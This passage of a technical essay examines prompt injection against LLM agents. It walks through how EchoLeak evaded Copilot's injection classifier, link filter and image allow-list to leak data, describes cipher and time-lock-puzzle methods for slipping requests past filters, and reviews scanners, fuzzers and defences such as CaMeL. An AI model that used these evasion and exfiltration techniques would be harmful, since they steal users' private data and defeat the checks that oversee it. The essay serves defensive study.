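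One of Microsoft's several defences along this route was a classifier that checked incoming text for prompt injection, but the email never mentioned AI and addressed its requests to a human reader. Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, a report from the team that found the flaw, notes that this makes such an email inherently difficult to detect. Ordinary work emails often contain requests, so a classifier that blocked every email with a request would be useless.

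Another defence removed links to outside websites from Copilot's replies, but it did not recognise every way of writing a link. The browser could load images only from a list of sites that excluded the attacker's. However, the list included a Microsoft service that would fetch an outside address on request, and the researchers used this service as a relay.

| Part | What it did | Did it work as built? | What a scan of its code could have shown |
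|---|---|---|---|
| Injection classifier | Let the email through | It made an error of a kind that every classifier sometimes makes | No faulty line |
| Retrieval | Found the email and added it to the model's input | Yes | That outside emails and internal files enter the same input |
| Model | Followed the email's instructions | Yes, in that its developers trained it to follow instructions | Nothing about how it would treat this email |
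| Link filter | Left the address in the reply | No | The missing ways of writing a link |
| Browser | Loaded the image automatically | Yes | Only its normal behaviour |
| List of permitted sites | Allowed a request to a Microsoft service | Yes | The service's presence on the list |
| Microsoft service | Fetched the attacker's address | Yes, though this was unsafe in combination with Copilot | That a stranger could choose which address it fetched |

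A scanner with access to all this code could therefore have found real faults. The link filter had a hidden fault that a programmer could fix by changing some lines, and taint tracking can detect a service that fetches any address it receives. But someone would have had to connect findings from several products to see that together they let private data leak, and no scan of the code could have shown that the model would obey this particular email.

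Ravia calls the central failure an "LLM scope violation", in which untrusted text makes a model draw on trusted data without the user's explicit consent. The report compares Copilot to a setuid program, a Unix program that runs with its owner's privileges no matter who starts it. An unprivileged program can misuse a setuid program to reach files it could not open itself, which is another example of the confused deputy problem. Willison (2025), commenting on the report, describes the general danger as a combination of access to private data, exposure to hostile text and a way to send data out.

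After some initial repairs in the spring, Microsoft fixed the problem on its own servers in May 2025, with no action needed from customers, and published an advisory on 11 June. Reddy and Gujral, who worked from public accounts and ran no experiments, cite reports that Copilot now strips certain links and images from outside emails. Microsoft also reportedly added options that restrict Copilot's use of outside messages in some contexts. These changes close particular routes or keep some untrusted text away from the model, but they don't give it a reliable way to determine whose instructions to follow.

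Microsoft's July 2025 account of its defences doesn't mention EchoLeak, but it describes the same approach. The company assumes that some injections will succeed and tries to prevent them from doing harm. After an earlier report of data theft through images, it blocked that technique deterministically and then looked for variants, such as certain untrusted links.

The official record does not fit this kind of attack well. GCVE's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2025) files EchoLeak under a general category for injection, defined as a failure to neutralise "special elements". In SQL injection, the special element is an apostrophe, which a program can find and neutralise, but the instructions in the EchoLeak email were ordinary sentences. The record also gives two severity scores, 9.3 out of 10 from Microsoft and 7.5 from the US National Vulnerability Database. Unlike the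 database's analysts, Microsoft judged that the attack reached beyond the vulnerable component and could alter some information.

Researchers at the security company Varonis found another such chain, SearchLeak, in Copilot's search for business customers. This time the victim had to click a link to a genuine Microsoft address, which passed the attacker's text to Copilot as a prompt. According to SC Media's *SearchLeak vulnerability allows data theft from Microsoft 365 Copilot Enterprise*, the chain combined this injection with a timing flaw in how the page displayed replies and a Bing service that fetched outside addresses. The last two are ordinary types of web vulnerability that code analysis can look for. Microsoft published its record of the flaw on 4 June 2026, about a year after announcing that it had fixed EchoLeak. The Next Web reports that Microsoft rated SearchLeak critical, although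 its numerical score was 6.5.

### Proofs about guardrails and filters

EchoLeak got past a classifier, and several researchers have tried to prove that no filter can ever be good enough. Most of this work is about jailbreaks and harmful content, but companies use similar filters against prompt injection.

*Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2026), published in *IEEE Security & Privacy*, makes the broadest claim. NIST, the US standards institute where Vassilev is a scientist, summarises the result as a proof that no finite set of guardrails is "universally robust against adversarial prompts".

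The proof in Vassilev (2025), a preprint, adapts Gregory Chaitin's version of Gödel's incompleteness theorem. It begins with the set of prompts that a policy blocks, which is infinite because adding harmless words to a forbidden prompt produces a longer forbidden prompt. For a given number *n*, there are fewer than 2^(*n*+1) programs of *n* bits or fewer, and each outputs at most one prompt. The statement "no program of *n* bits or fewer outputs the prompt *x*" is therefore true of infinitely many blocked prompts.

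A program could search through all the blocked prompts and all possible proofs until it finds a valid proof of this statement for some *x*, and then output *x*. The program consists of a fixed part and the number *n*, which takes about log₂ *n* bits to write. If the fixed part is 10,000 bits long and *n* is a million, the whole program has about 10,020 bits. If it found a proof, it would output *x* despite being much shorter than a million bits, which the proof rules out. The search therefore never succeeds. The statement is true of some prompts, but no checker can verify it for any of them.

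This argument shows that certain facts about the lengths of programs are unprovable. Vassilev concludes from it that some adversarial prompts will evade any policy, but this does not follow. The unprovable facts don't concern whether a prompt is harmful, and the policy already blocks the prompts used in the proof. A guardrail that blocks every prompt is also a counterexample, because it is finite and nothing evades it. The theorem doesn't specify how many legitimate requests a guardrail must let through, which a theorem about guardrails would have to do.

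A second version of the theorem, for models that accept only prompts of limited length, has another gap. In one of the two cases it considers, the statement is false for every blocked prompt, so failing to verify it is not a limitation of the checker. Vassilev's practical advice is to keep searching for new attacks, update the guardrails and prepare to recover quickly. That advice may well be right, but the long record of successful attacks supports it better than the theorem does.

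*LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) gives a narrower and more convincing result about filters that read a model's output and decide from its meaning whether to let it through. Part of the argument uses Rice's theorem, since a model can output programs. The paper acknowledges that the theorem doesn't strictly apply to real computers, and its main result avoids the problem by considering only outputs up to a fixed length.

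The result assumes that the model can apply any reversible transformation the recipient describes, such as a cipher, and that the filter has no information about which transformations the recipient can undo. An encoded secret counts as forbidden if the recipient can decode it. Suppose a filter forbids a certain password but permits the sentence "It will rain tomorrow". Some cipher turns the password into that sentence, so the filter can't distinguish a forecast from the encoded password. The same is true of every other permitted output, so a filter that never lets an encoded secret through must block everything.

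Glukhov and colleagues also consider what someone could learn by combining many separate answers. Even if the filter permits only two sentences, one can stand for 0 and the other for 1. Leaking a 100-character secret, at eight bits per character, would then take 800 answers. Microsoft mentions a similar channel, in which the attacker learns one bit by observing whether an assistant called a tool.

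This result depends heavily on how a forbidden output is defined. By this definition, almost any sentence is suspicious, because someone might have a private code in which it means something else. A practical filter only has to make such codes difficult to use. The strict result also doesn't cover a filter that reads the whole conversation, where the instructions for the cipher might be visible. Glukhov and colleagues note that the models of 2023 often made mistakes when they followed complicated instructions. That obstacle to attackers is weaker now that models are far more capable.

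For the mail assistant, the attacker would be the person who decodes the message. The result suggests that a company cannot rely on a filter that checks outgoing messages for secrets. But the company can restrict who receives messages without having to judge what they mean. If the assistant can't send anything to strangers, directly or through an image, a cipher doesn't help the attacker. Glukhov and colleagues recommend this kind of access control and argue that developers should treat the problem as a security problem rather than a machine-learning one.

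In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) examine filters that read a prompt before the model does. They prove that for some models, no filter that uses much less computation than the model can distinguish harmful prompts from innocent ones. They assume this limit on computation because a filter with the same abilities as the model could replace it.

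Their construction uses a time-lock puzzle, which is quick to create but takes a fixed amount of work to solve. The creator multiplies two large primes, *p* and *q*, to get *n*, and chooses a number *r*. The solution is

*r*^(2^*t*) mod *n*,

which is the remainder when that enormous power is divided by *n*. To find it, a solver squares *r* and takes the remainder, then does the same to the result, *t* times in all. As far as anyone knows, this can't be sped up by sharing the work among many computers. The creator, who knows *p* and *q*, can first replace the exponent 2^*t* with its remainder on division by (*p* − 1)(*q* − 1).

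With the primes 7 and 11, *n* is 77 and (*p* − 1)(*q* − 1) is 60. If *r* is 2 and *t* is 10, the solver has to square ten times. The creator can instead divide 2^10, or 1,024, by 60 to get a remainder of 4, then calculate 2^4 = 16. With realistic values, the solver may need billions of steps, while the creator needs only thousands.

The attacker encrypts a harmful request, using the solution to a puzzle as the key, and hides it in an innocent-looking prompt. Language models generate text by choosing at random among likely next words. The attacker generates the prompt using the encrypted request and the puzzle in place of the random numbers that normally determine these choices, so the prompt reads like ordinary text. The receiving model recovers the numbers from the prompt, solves the puzzle, decrypts the request and carries it out. The filter doesn't have time to solve the puzzle, and without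 the solution it cannot distinguish the encrypted request from random numbers.

The proof assumes that time-lock puzzles exist, that there are very many innocent prompts, and that the filter has no access to the model's weights. Most importantly, it requires a model built to look for such puzzles. If the model and the attacker also share a secret key, even a filter with much more computing power will fail. Ball and colleagues prove a similar result about filters that read outputs, which holds even if the filter runs for longer than the model. For this result, they also have to construct a standard of harm that depends on solving a puzzle.

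Ball and colleagues admit that the models in their proofs behave in contrived ways, but argue that cryptographers have often seen contrived weaknesses turn into real attacks. They cite the theft of over $60 million in 2016 through a flaw in contracts on the Ethereum blockchain that had once seemed purely theoretical. Shafi Goldwasser worked on both this paper and the proof about undetectable backdoors, and the two results have the same limitation. They prove that some model defeats the defence, but not that an ordinary model does. That is still a good reason not to rely on a filter around a model that an untrusted company trained.

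In practice, a filter that uses less compute than the model it protects may fail to interpret some text that the model can. An attacker can exploit that difference without any cryptography. The EchoLeak email did not need to, because it was written in plain English. A much more capable filter could have interpreted every word correctly and still classified the email as a request to the employee.

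### The cost of finding an attack

Even a flawless proof that every useful guardrail has some prompt that defeats it would not show that anyone can find that prompt. Every password-protected account has an input that opens it, namely the password, and the account is secure because finding the password takes too long. Guessing a password of 128 random bits takes about 2^127 attempts on average. Vassilev accepts this point. In NIST's announcement, the stated goal is to make finding new exploits take more resources than attackers have, and the proof gives attackers no method for finding them.

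We can expect guessing a random password to take many attempts, because a wrong guess reveals almost nothing about the right one. Nobody has a comparable argument that a successful attack on a language model is hard to find. An attacker can learn from a refusal or a partial success and reword the next attempt. David C warns against filters that block known phrases because there are endless ways to rephrase an attack. Ravia reports that Microsoft's classifier was easy to get past. An attack that works against one system may also work against others, so several attackers can benefit from a single search.

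David C expects attackers will usually have to refine their text over several attempts, and recommends that organisations log the model's inputs, outputs and tool calls. A series of failed calls may reveal an attack before it succeeds. This helps only if the attempts take place on the organisation's own system, because an attacker who can buy access to the same product can practise elsewhere first.

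### People can be confused too

A critic of the NCSC's argument could point out that people are confusable deputies too. An accounts employee may pay a criminal after receiving a forged email from the chief executive. Companies still let employees make payments, though nobody can prove that an employee will never be tricked. They set limits, require a second signature for large sums, and have staff confirm changes of bank details by telephone.

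This is a good reply to anyone who thinks a component must be impossible to fool before it can do responsible work. It is less effective against David C, who also recommends limiting the damage and accepting some risk. The comparison with people helps show which limits make sense. A company that wouldn't let a new employee send confidential files to strangers without asking has little reason to let the mail assistant do so.

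But the same limits may not be enough for a model. A trick that fools one employee may fail with the next, who may also warn the others. Many companies use copies of the same model, so an email that works on one assistant may work on thousands before anyone notices. An assistant can also read and act on hundreds of messages in the time an employee takes to read a few. However, a company can restrict an assistant more tightly than it could a person, for example by giving it access to a single folder for a single task and recording everything it does.

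One defense is to ask the user for approval before a risky action. In Outlook, Copilot can draft an email, but the user has to approve the text and send it. Microsoft considers this very effective against data theft and unintended actions, but acknowledges that it makes the product less convenient. It also depends on the user reading the draft, and someone who has approved fifty harmless drafts may not look closely at the next one.

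## What code analysis can find in an agent, and designs that let it find more

A company that wants to limit what a confused mail assistant can do must first know where a stranger's text could do harm. A scanner can't predict which sentence will fool the model, but it can find exposures, or routes through which untrusted text can reach a model that has access to private data or powerful tools. This is the best argument for scanning an agent's code.

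### The exposure in the mail assistant

Reduced to its essentials, the program that runs the assistant might contain these lines:

`context = system_prompt + memory + request`

`context = context + read_mail()`

`call = model(context)`

`send_message(call.recipient, call.text, call.attachment)`

An analyst lists `read_mail` as a source, because anyone can email the user, and `send_message` as a sink, because it can send private files outside the company. Taint passes from the email to `context` by the usual rule for joined strings. At the third line, the analyst has to assume how taint passes through the model, because the repository contains no code that relates the model's output to its input. The cautious assumption is that the output is tainted whenever the input is. The recipient, text and attachment passed to `send_message` are then all tainted, and the scanner reports the path.

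Suppose the developers replace a model that obeys one hostile email in ten with one that obeys one in a million. Only the model's name changes in the repository, and the scanner reports the same path because its analysis doesn't depend on how the model behaves. It would report that path even if the new model had resisted every attack anyone had tried.

The alert therefore doesn't help a developer choose between models, but for the same reason, the developer can act on it without knowing anything about the attack. If the program asks the user before sending anything to an outside address, no email can get a file sent to an outsider without the user's approval, whatever the email says and whichever model reads it. Likewise, the shop's programmer could prevent SQL injection without knowing what an attacker would type.

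However, the alert also describes the assistant's intended function. Any assistant that reads and sends mail has this path, and developers who cannot remove an alert without removing the product will soon ignore it. To be useful, a report must also include details such as which private data shares the model's input, which tools the model can call afterwards, and what checks lie along the path. EchoLeak depended on a combination of such conditions.

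### What scanners now check

In July 2026, GitHub announced that CodeQL 2.26.0, a new version of its static analysis tool, can check JavaScript and TypeScript programs for system prompt injection. The check uses ordinary taint tracking, with user-supplied values as sources and the places where developers write instructions for a model as sinks. *System prompt injection*, GitHub's documentation for the check, lists system prompts and tool descriptions as sinks.

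In the documentation's main example, a web application takes a "persona" from the visitor's request and joins it to the system prompt, so the visitor can write part of the developer's standing instructions. GitHub rates the problem's severity 7.8 and the check's precision high. It files the check under CWE-1427, MITRE's entry for prompt injection. That entry does not list static analysis as a detection method, but static analysis works for at least this form of the weakness.

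GitHub suggests two repairs. The program can check the persona against a fixed list, such as pirate, teacher and poet, and reject anything else, so the visitor cannot add text of their own. Or the program can put the persona in a message marked as the user's, and the developer can use the system prompt to tell the model not to follow any other instructions in that message. Both repairs remove the alert, so a team that only counts remaining alerts would not notice that the second relies on the model's training to make it rank the developer's instructions above the user's.

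These checks are hard to extend to the user's own messages. *[Javascript] Prompt Injection queries* (BazookaMusic, 2026), a draft contribution to CodeQL, proposed a companion check for untrusted text that reaches a user message. User messages are meant to carry such text, so the check can produce many false alarms, and the draft gave it a low precision rating that keeps it out of CodeQL's standard sets.

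Another question for the draft was whether a guardrail counts as a sanitiser. For system prompts, BazookaMusic decided that it doesn't, because guardrails are non-deterministic. For user messages, the check treats text that goes through OpenAI's guardrail library as safe, although the draft acknowledges that a developer could misconfigure the library or that it might not stop a given attack. This is a reasonable way to keep the number of alerts manageable, but a message that passes the check has only gone through a filter, and filters of this kind let the EchoLeak email through.

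Maria's email reaches the mail assistant as the result of a tool call, not through the system prompt, so the check for system prompts would find nothing wrong. GitHub's scan for AI applications does look for indirect prompt injection in proposed changes, but enabling the AI scan for ordinary vulnerabilities does not turn it on. The list of sources for such a scan can become very long. MITRE advises developers to treat any external source that may contain untrusted data as potentially malicious, and gives Wikipedia as an example of the sources that AI systems draw on.

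### Faults in an agent's tools

Many of an agent's vulnerabilities are in its tools, where the older methods of analysis work well. Agents often reach tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard Anthropic introduced in 2024. A program called an MCP server offers the tools, and the model receives each tool's name, description and list of inputs, but not its code. *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (Shi, Fu and colleagues, 2026) collected 53 known vulnerabilities in 45 of these servers. In 81% of the vulnerabilities, untrusted input reached a sensitive operation, which is the pattern that taint tracking looks for.

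One of these servers had a tool that converted web pages to a simple text format. The tool accepted almost any address, so an attacker who could influence which address the model chose could make the server fetch private pages from its own network. A contributor added a filter to block such requests, but a user later pointed out that it could be bypassed. The model had little warning against these requests. Shi and colleagues examined 1,856 tools on popular servers and found that only 7% had descriptions that mentioned any security restriction.

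The 81% is a share of reported vulnerabilities. Reviewers know how to look for an unchecked web address, and vulnerability databases have a category for it, whereas a strange decision by a model may never lead to a report. The figure is good evidence that old kinds of fault are common in agents' tools, but not that they account for four-fifths of the ways agents fail.

General-purpose scanners miss some of these faults because they do not identify which functions a model can call. *AGENT AUDIT* (Zhang, Nian and Zhao, 2026) describes Agent Audit, a scanner that looks for the markings developers use to offer a Python function to a model. It traces the function's inputs to dangerous operations and assigns a higher confidence score to a finding inside such a function (0.90 on a scale from 0 to 1) than to one elsewhere (0.55). It also searches for exposed passwords and reads the settings files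 that connect an agent to its MCP servers, which can reveal that a tool has access to far more of the disk than it needs.

Zhang and colleagues tested Agent Audit on 22 samples containing 42 vulnerabilities. It found 40, with six false alarms. Semgrep, a widely used general scanner, found ten, with no false alarms. The comparison favours Agent Audit because its developers also built the benchmark, and because 22 of the 42 vulnerabilities are in MCP settings or involve exposed credentials. Semgrep found only one of those 22. The result mainly confirms that a scanner finds more when it reads an agent's settings as well as its code.

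A more basic limit is that Agent Audit follows data only within a single function. If the mail assistant's search tool passes a file name to a second function that builds the database query, the scanner stops tracking the file name. Its developers say it also does not simulate prompt injection while an agent runs.

### From an alert to a vulnerability

Suppose three tools each contain the same function for running system commands. The first runs whatever command the model supplies. The second accepts a command from the model but replaces it with a fixed one before running it. The third checks the command against a list of permitted ones. A scanner that searches only for the dangerous function gives the same alert for all three.

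*Beyond Predefined Sinks* (Cui, 2026) uses an example like this to argue that scanners should report an operation's context. Its tool, AgentSecGraph, still starts from a predefined list of dangerous operations, despite the paper's title. For each one it finds, it traces the input backwards to see whether it could come from the model or from outside, and records any check along the way. In the example, it would separate the tool with the fixed command from the other two and note the possible protection in the last.

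Cui ran the analysis on 67 open-source agent projects with 37,542 source files, which took 51 minutes on a laptop. It found 23,866 sensitive operations. For 41% of them it found evidence that outside or model-supplied data could influence the operation, and for 13% it found a possible safeguard. The share with evidence of influence ranged from 84% for operations that write files to 2% for control of a browser, and was 11% for calls to external tools. Cui warns that these differences reflect what the analyser can trace, not how often the operations are unsafe. Calls to external tools are central to what agents do, so the low figure for them is a serious gap.

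Separately, Cui reproduced 22 sensitive behaviours in 13 projects under controlled conditions. One was a confirmed vulnerability and another was still in disclosure. The other 20 did not count as vulnerabilities because of some protection or restriction on use. Cui did not choose these cases at random, so they cannot be used to estimate what share of alerts matter. But they show that tracing data to a dangerous operation and observing that operation run is not enough to establish a security failure.

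Fuzzers for agents provide such demonstrations automatically. AgentFuzz, which Liu and colleagues presented at USENIX Security 2025, uses a language model to write requests that should exercise particular features of an agent. It then estimates how close each request came to a dangerous operation and varies the most promising ones. AgentFuzz found 34 previously unknown vulnerabilities in 20 open-source agents.

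A sequence of tool calls can be unsafe even when each call seems reasonable. If a user asks an agent for a patch for a bug, the agent may search the web, download a result, save it as a file and run it, even though a stranger wrote the program. *ChainFuzzer* (Wu, Nan and colleagues, 2026) presents a fuzzer that looks for such sequences by combining static analysis of the tools with tests of the running agent.

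ChainFuzzer first marks each tool whose code lets an input reach a dangerous operation. It then works backwards to find tools that could supply that input, either directly, as when a search returns a web address, or through a shared file or database. A language model discards tool sequences that no realistic task would need. In 20 popular open-source agents with 998 tools, ChainFuzzer found 2,388 candidate sequences. Wu and colleagues checked 200 by hand and found every link correct in 183.

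ChainFuzzer must next get the agent to follow a chosen sequence of tool calls, since the model decides which tool to call. It writes a request, compares the agent's calls with the intended ones, and revises the request where they differ. It accepts a request once the agent has followed the sequence five times in a row. In the sample of 200 sequences, this raised the share of runs that followed the intended sequence from 27% to 95%. Finally, ChainFuzzer inserts a hostile test value and checks whether it reaches the dangerous operation.

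Wu and colleagues report 365 vulnerabilities in 19 of the 20 agents, 302 of which needed more than one tool. The search took 68 hours and about 121 million tokens. In a sample of confirmed vulnerabilities, only 18% of first attempts succeeded, since the model's refusals stopped most of them, but 89% succeeded with revised test values. A developer who sees the first attempt fail might wrongly conclude that the tool is safe.

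The gap between 365 vulnerabilities in 20 agents and one confirmed vulnerability among 22 behaviours arises partly because the two studies define a vulnerability differently. For command execution, ChainFuzzer counts a success when a hostile test value influences the arguments of the dangerous operation. Cui also considers who can supply the value, what they are already allowed to do, and how people deploy the agent. In 225 of the 365 cases, the hostile value came from the user. Such a case is serious if the agent runs on a company's server and strangers can use it. If the agent runs on the user's own computer, the user could have typed the same command without it. The other 140 cases, in which the value came from content the agent read, are closer to the mail assistant's problem.

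### Why taint tracking breaks at the model

All these tools need a rule for how taint passes through the model. Suppose the mail assistant reads 20 emails, one from a stranger, and then makes 30 tool calls. If any tainted input taints all of the model's output, then all 30 calls carry the stranger's taint, even one that sets a reminder the user dictated word for word, so the analyst learns only that the assistant read an email from a stranger.

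The opposite rule is to treat the output as tainted only where it repeats the stranger's words. But a model can summarise or translate the email without keeping any of those words, so all 30 calls may appear clean even if the email caused one of them. In ordinary code, the tool can avoid both extremes by following each value through the statements that use it, but it can't do this in a model because all the text goes through the same arithmetic.

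*Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Wen and Tang, 2026) distinguishes three ways information can pass from a source to a sink in an agent. First, the content may arrive in a new form, for example when a confidential note becomes a polished paragraph in a report. Second, the source may influence the agent's choice of action without any of its content appearing in that action. In ordinary code that choice would be an `if` statement that an analyser could read, but in an agent it happens in the model's weights. Third, the agent may store the information in its memory and use it days later, in a session whose log contains no trace of the original source.

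NeuroTaint looks for these flows in a log of the agent's requests, written reasoning, tool calls and memory use after the agent has run, rather than trying to predict them from the code. It uses the log to build a graph of where each piece of text came from, and saves the graph with the agent's memory so that a later session can recover the source. For each sensitive action, it checks the action's contents against earlier sources for shared words and similar meaning. If it finds neither, it removes a source or replaces it with neutral text and estimates whether the agent would still have taken the action.

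This last test resembles a controlled experiment. If the assistant searches the user's files after reading a stranger's email, but not after reading a neutral one, the stranger's email probably caused the search. The test also gives a positive result for Maria's email, which the user did want the assistant to act on, because the assistant would not have searched for the draft budget if Maria had not asked for it. Tracing can show that an email influenced the assistant, but a rule or a person must decide whether that influence was legitimate. Cai and colleagues leave that decision to the user.

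Cai and colleagues tested NeuroTaint on TaintBench, a set of 400 scenarios they built from 20 agent frameworks. About 92% of the flows it reported were real, and it found about 94% of the real flows. Its F1 score, which combines the two figures, was 0.928, against 0.522 for FIDES, an earlier system that relies on labels and known routes between tools. FIDES flags any route from a web page to a report, so it cannot tell ordinary research from a report that leaks a patient's details. However, NeuroTaint's large advantage is unsurprising, because Cai and colleagues designed the benchmark around the three kinds of flow it looks for. NeuroTaint also runs its analysis after the agent has acted, so it can help investigators find out why the mail assistant sent a file but cannot prevent the file from being sent.

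AgentArmor (Wang et al., 2025) applies a similar idea while the agent is running. It treats the sequence of calls so far as a program and builds a graph of which data and decisions depend on which others. It attaches security labels to the data and tools, and checks the labels against rules before a call goes ahead. The log records what the model read and did, but not which words led to which action, so AgentArmor has to infer those dependencies. An attacker who causes a wrong inference may get past the check.

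Wang and colleagues tested AgentArmor on AgentDojo, a benchmark that Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues published in 2024. It simulates an office with email and files, a bank, a travel service and a workplace chat, and contains 97 agent tasks. Its 629 security tests place hostile instructions in content that the agent reads while working on a task. Ordinary code then inspects the final state of the simulation to check whether the agent completed the user's task and whether it did what the attacker wanted. The attacker's goal must be concrete, such as a payment to a particular account, which gives the benchmark a reliable test oracle.

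AgentArmor reduced the share of attacks that succeeded to 3%, while the agent completed only about 1% fewer of its tasks. This is a good result for a defence that doesn't change the agent's design. But an attack that succeeds 3% of the time is still worth repeating for an attacker, and a benchmark of prepared attacks doesn't show how well AgentArmor would work against someone who had studied it.

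### CaMeL

The difficulty arises because the same model reads a stranger's words and chooses the next action. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov et al., 2025) describes CaMeL, a design from Google, Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich that separates these jobs. CaMeL builds on Willison's 2023 proposal to use two models with different permissions.

Suppose the user again asks the assistant to find out what Maria needs for tomorrow's meeting and send it to her. One model, the planner, sees this request and the descriptions of the tools, but never sees an email or a file. It writes a short program:

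`mail = latest_mail_from("Maria")`

`need = read("Which document does this email ask for?", mail)`

`file = search_files(need)`

`send_message(contact("Maria"), file)`

The `read` function calls another model, the reader, which has no tools. The reader receives Maria's email and the planner's question, and returns an answer in the form the planner specified, here the name of a document. An instruction in the email may still cause the reader to return the wrong answer. But the reader can do nothing else, and the planner never receives the answer, so the email cannot make the planner add a step.

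An interpreter, which is ordinary code, runs the program one line at a time. It gives each value a label recording where the value came from and who may see it. The label on `file` records that the file came from the user's disk, that an email influenced its selection, and which people already have access to it. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the labels against policies the developers wrote. One policy might let the assistant send a file to people who can already open it, but require the assistant to ask the user before sending it to anyone else.

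Now suppose Maria's email contains a hidden instruction to send everyone's salaries to a stranger. In the worst case, the reader returns "salaries" as the name of the document, and the search finds the salary file. The stranger still receives nothing, because the program takes the recipient from the user's contacts and never reads an address from the email. Maria does not receive the file either unless the user approves, because only the user and the personnel department have access to it.

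CaMeL, whose full name includes the word "capabilities", resembles Hardy's remedy for the confused compiler. The authority to send a message comes from the user's request through the planner's program, and the email adds none. The labels also solve the taint problem. The mail assistant's original design put everything into one long input, so its single output depended on all of it. In CaMeL, the reader processes one email at a time and produces one value, so the interpreter can record that the email influenced `need` and `file` but not the recipient. A static analyser could determine the same thing from the four lines before the program runs.

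With CaMeL, an agent completed 77% of AgentDojo's tasks, compared with 84% for an agent with no defence. It also used nearly three times as many tokens, because it had to write programs, correct its errors and call two models. CaMeL's protection follows from its design, provided that the interpreter works correctly and the policies are right, whereas AgentArmor's 3% is a measured rate.

The average hides a limitation that matters for the mail assistant: the planner has to choose all the steps without reading the email. If Maria writes that she needs the budget or, if it isn't ready, a meeting with whoever is preparing it, the program above has no step for arranging a meeting. A user might also ask the assistant to do whatever Maria's email says. AgentDojo contains tasks of this kind, and CaMeL fails them because it is designed to prevent an email from choosing the actions.

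Someone also has to write the policies and maintain the lists of who may see what. The assistant keeps asking for approval if the policies are too strict, and the interpreter will permit a leak if they are too loose. Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues also describe side channels, which reveal information through the pattern of a program's actions instead of their contents. For example, if a program contacts an outside website once for every item on a private list, the website's owner can learn the list's length by counting the visits. CaMeL has a stricter mode that treats everything inside a loop or branch as dependent on the data that controls it. This closes some of these channels but also blocks more harmless actions.

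### Simpler designs

Many agents do not need a planner that writes programs. In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025), Beurer-Kellner and colleagues start from the principle that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any consequential action. They doubt that general-purpose agents built on current language models can reliably guarantee this, but think that agents built for a particular job often can. They describe six design patterns, each of which makes the agent less flexible.

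| Pattern | Example | What the agent gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of replies or links for a shop's customer, and never reads the results of its actions | Any action that is not on the list |
| Plan, then execute | The assistant commits to reading today's mail and writing to Maria before it opens any mail | Changing the plan; a hostile email can still alter what the message says |
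| Map-reduce | A separate call to the model examines each email and may answer only "invoice" or "not an invoice"; ordinary code counts the answers | Comparing the emails freely; a hostile email can still get itself misclassified |
| Dual model | One model calls the tools and handles emails only as numbered items; another, without tools, reads them | Choosing actions on the basis of what the emails contain |
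| Code, then execute | A model writes a program before reading any mail, as in CaMeL | Steps that nobody could foresee |
| Context minimisation | The shop's chatbot turns a customer's question into a database query, then discards the question before it composes the answer | Details of the question that the query did not capture |

Planning in advance prevents an email from adding a recipient, but a hostile email could still put false or private information into the message to Maria. An action selector prevents this too, because the model chooses among messages that the company has already written. A chatbot that answers questions about opening hours and deliveries may lose little from this restriction, but the mail assistant could not do its job with prewritten messages.

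All of these designs give a code scanner something definite to check. If the plan is fixed before any email arrives, a scanner can check whether the code has a path from an email's text to the choice of tool or recipient. When the developers remove that path, the alert disappears because the email can no longer influence the choice, whatever model they use. Moving the visitor's persona from the system prompt to a user message also made an alert disappear, but the visitor's text could still influence everything the model did.

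### Guarantees and false information

A company may be unable to define exactly what it means for an assistant to obey a stranger's email. With a design such as CaMeL, it can instead state a rule about ordinary code, such as that the assistant never sends a file to someone outside the file's list of permitted readers unless the user approves. Every term in that rule corresponds to something in the program, so the company could test the interpreter against it, scan for ways around the permission check, or attempt a formal proof like those that exist for much larger programs. The proof would hold for every email, including those written to fool the model, because it would not depend on the model's answers.

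Any mistake in the list carries over to the permitted readers. If someone has given a supplier access to the wrong folder, the assistant may send the supplier a confidential file without violating the policy. The design also doesn't resolve the confusion between the two Marias. If `contact("Maria")` returns the supplier and she can already open the draft budget, the program runs as the planner wrote it and sends the message to the wrong person.

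These designs also don't determine whether what the assistant reads is true. For example, a user might ask for a summary of the day's mail when one email falsely says that tomorrow's meeting has moved to Thursday. The assistant is allowed to read the email and report its contents. No private data leaves the company and no forbidden tool runs, but the user misses the meeting. An email could also contain instructions that make the assistant misreport it, so that an honest message about a delay appears in the summary as good news. Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues exclude such attacks from CaMeL's guarantees because they change only the text that the user sees.

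False information does more damage when the assistant has to act on it. If the user asks it to pay a supplier's invoice, the account number has to come from the invoice. CaMeL can label the number as coming from an email, and a policy can allow payment only to accounts the company has used before. But suppliers sometimes change banks, and a genuine invoice with a new account number carries the same label as a forged one. The interpreter can pause and prompt the user, who then has to phone the supplier to check whether the invoice is genuine.

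## Failures from unforeseen input and from combinations of parts

The mix-up between the two Marias can happen without an attacker, whereas a forged invoice is written to make the mail assistant pay the wrong account. A supplier named Maria can cause the mix-up by emailing the user for the first time, because the assistant then has two contacts with that name and its developers tested it with only one.

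### Hostile and unforeseen input

Hostile input is input that someone crafted to make a system fail. Unforeseen input is input that the developers and testers did not plan for, and its author usually means no harm. Both can trigger the same failure, but hostile input can trigger it far more often. Suppose the assistant fails on one email in a million. A user who receives 50 emails a day has about a 2% chance of encountering the failure in a year. If a million people use the assistant, about 50 of them encounter it every day. An attacker who finds such an email can send it to all million users.

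A tester therefore needs both random sampling and deliberate search. Running the assistant on a random sample of real emails gives a fair estimate of how often it fails in ordinary use, but a sample of 10,000 has only a 1% chance of including the one email in a million that causes a failure. The tester has to search for such emails deliberately to learn what an attacker could do.

Unforeseen input can also be common. It may be missing from the sample because something changed afterwards, for instance when two companies merge and every user has twice as many contacts. A filter for hostile text doesn't catch the supplier's email, which contains nothing hostile. But the same repair often works for both hostile and unforeseen input. If the assistant has to ask the user before a file leaves the company, the user can stop the file from going to a thief or to the wrong Maria.

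### When the surroundings differ from the instructions

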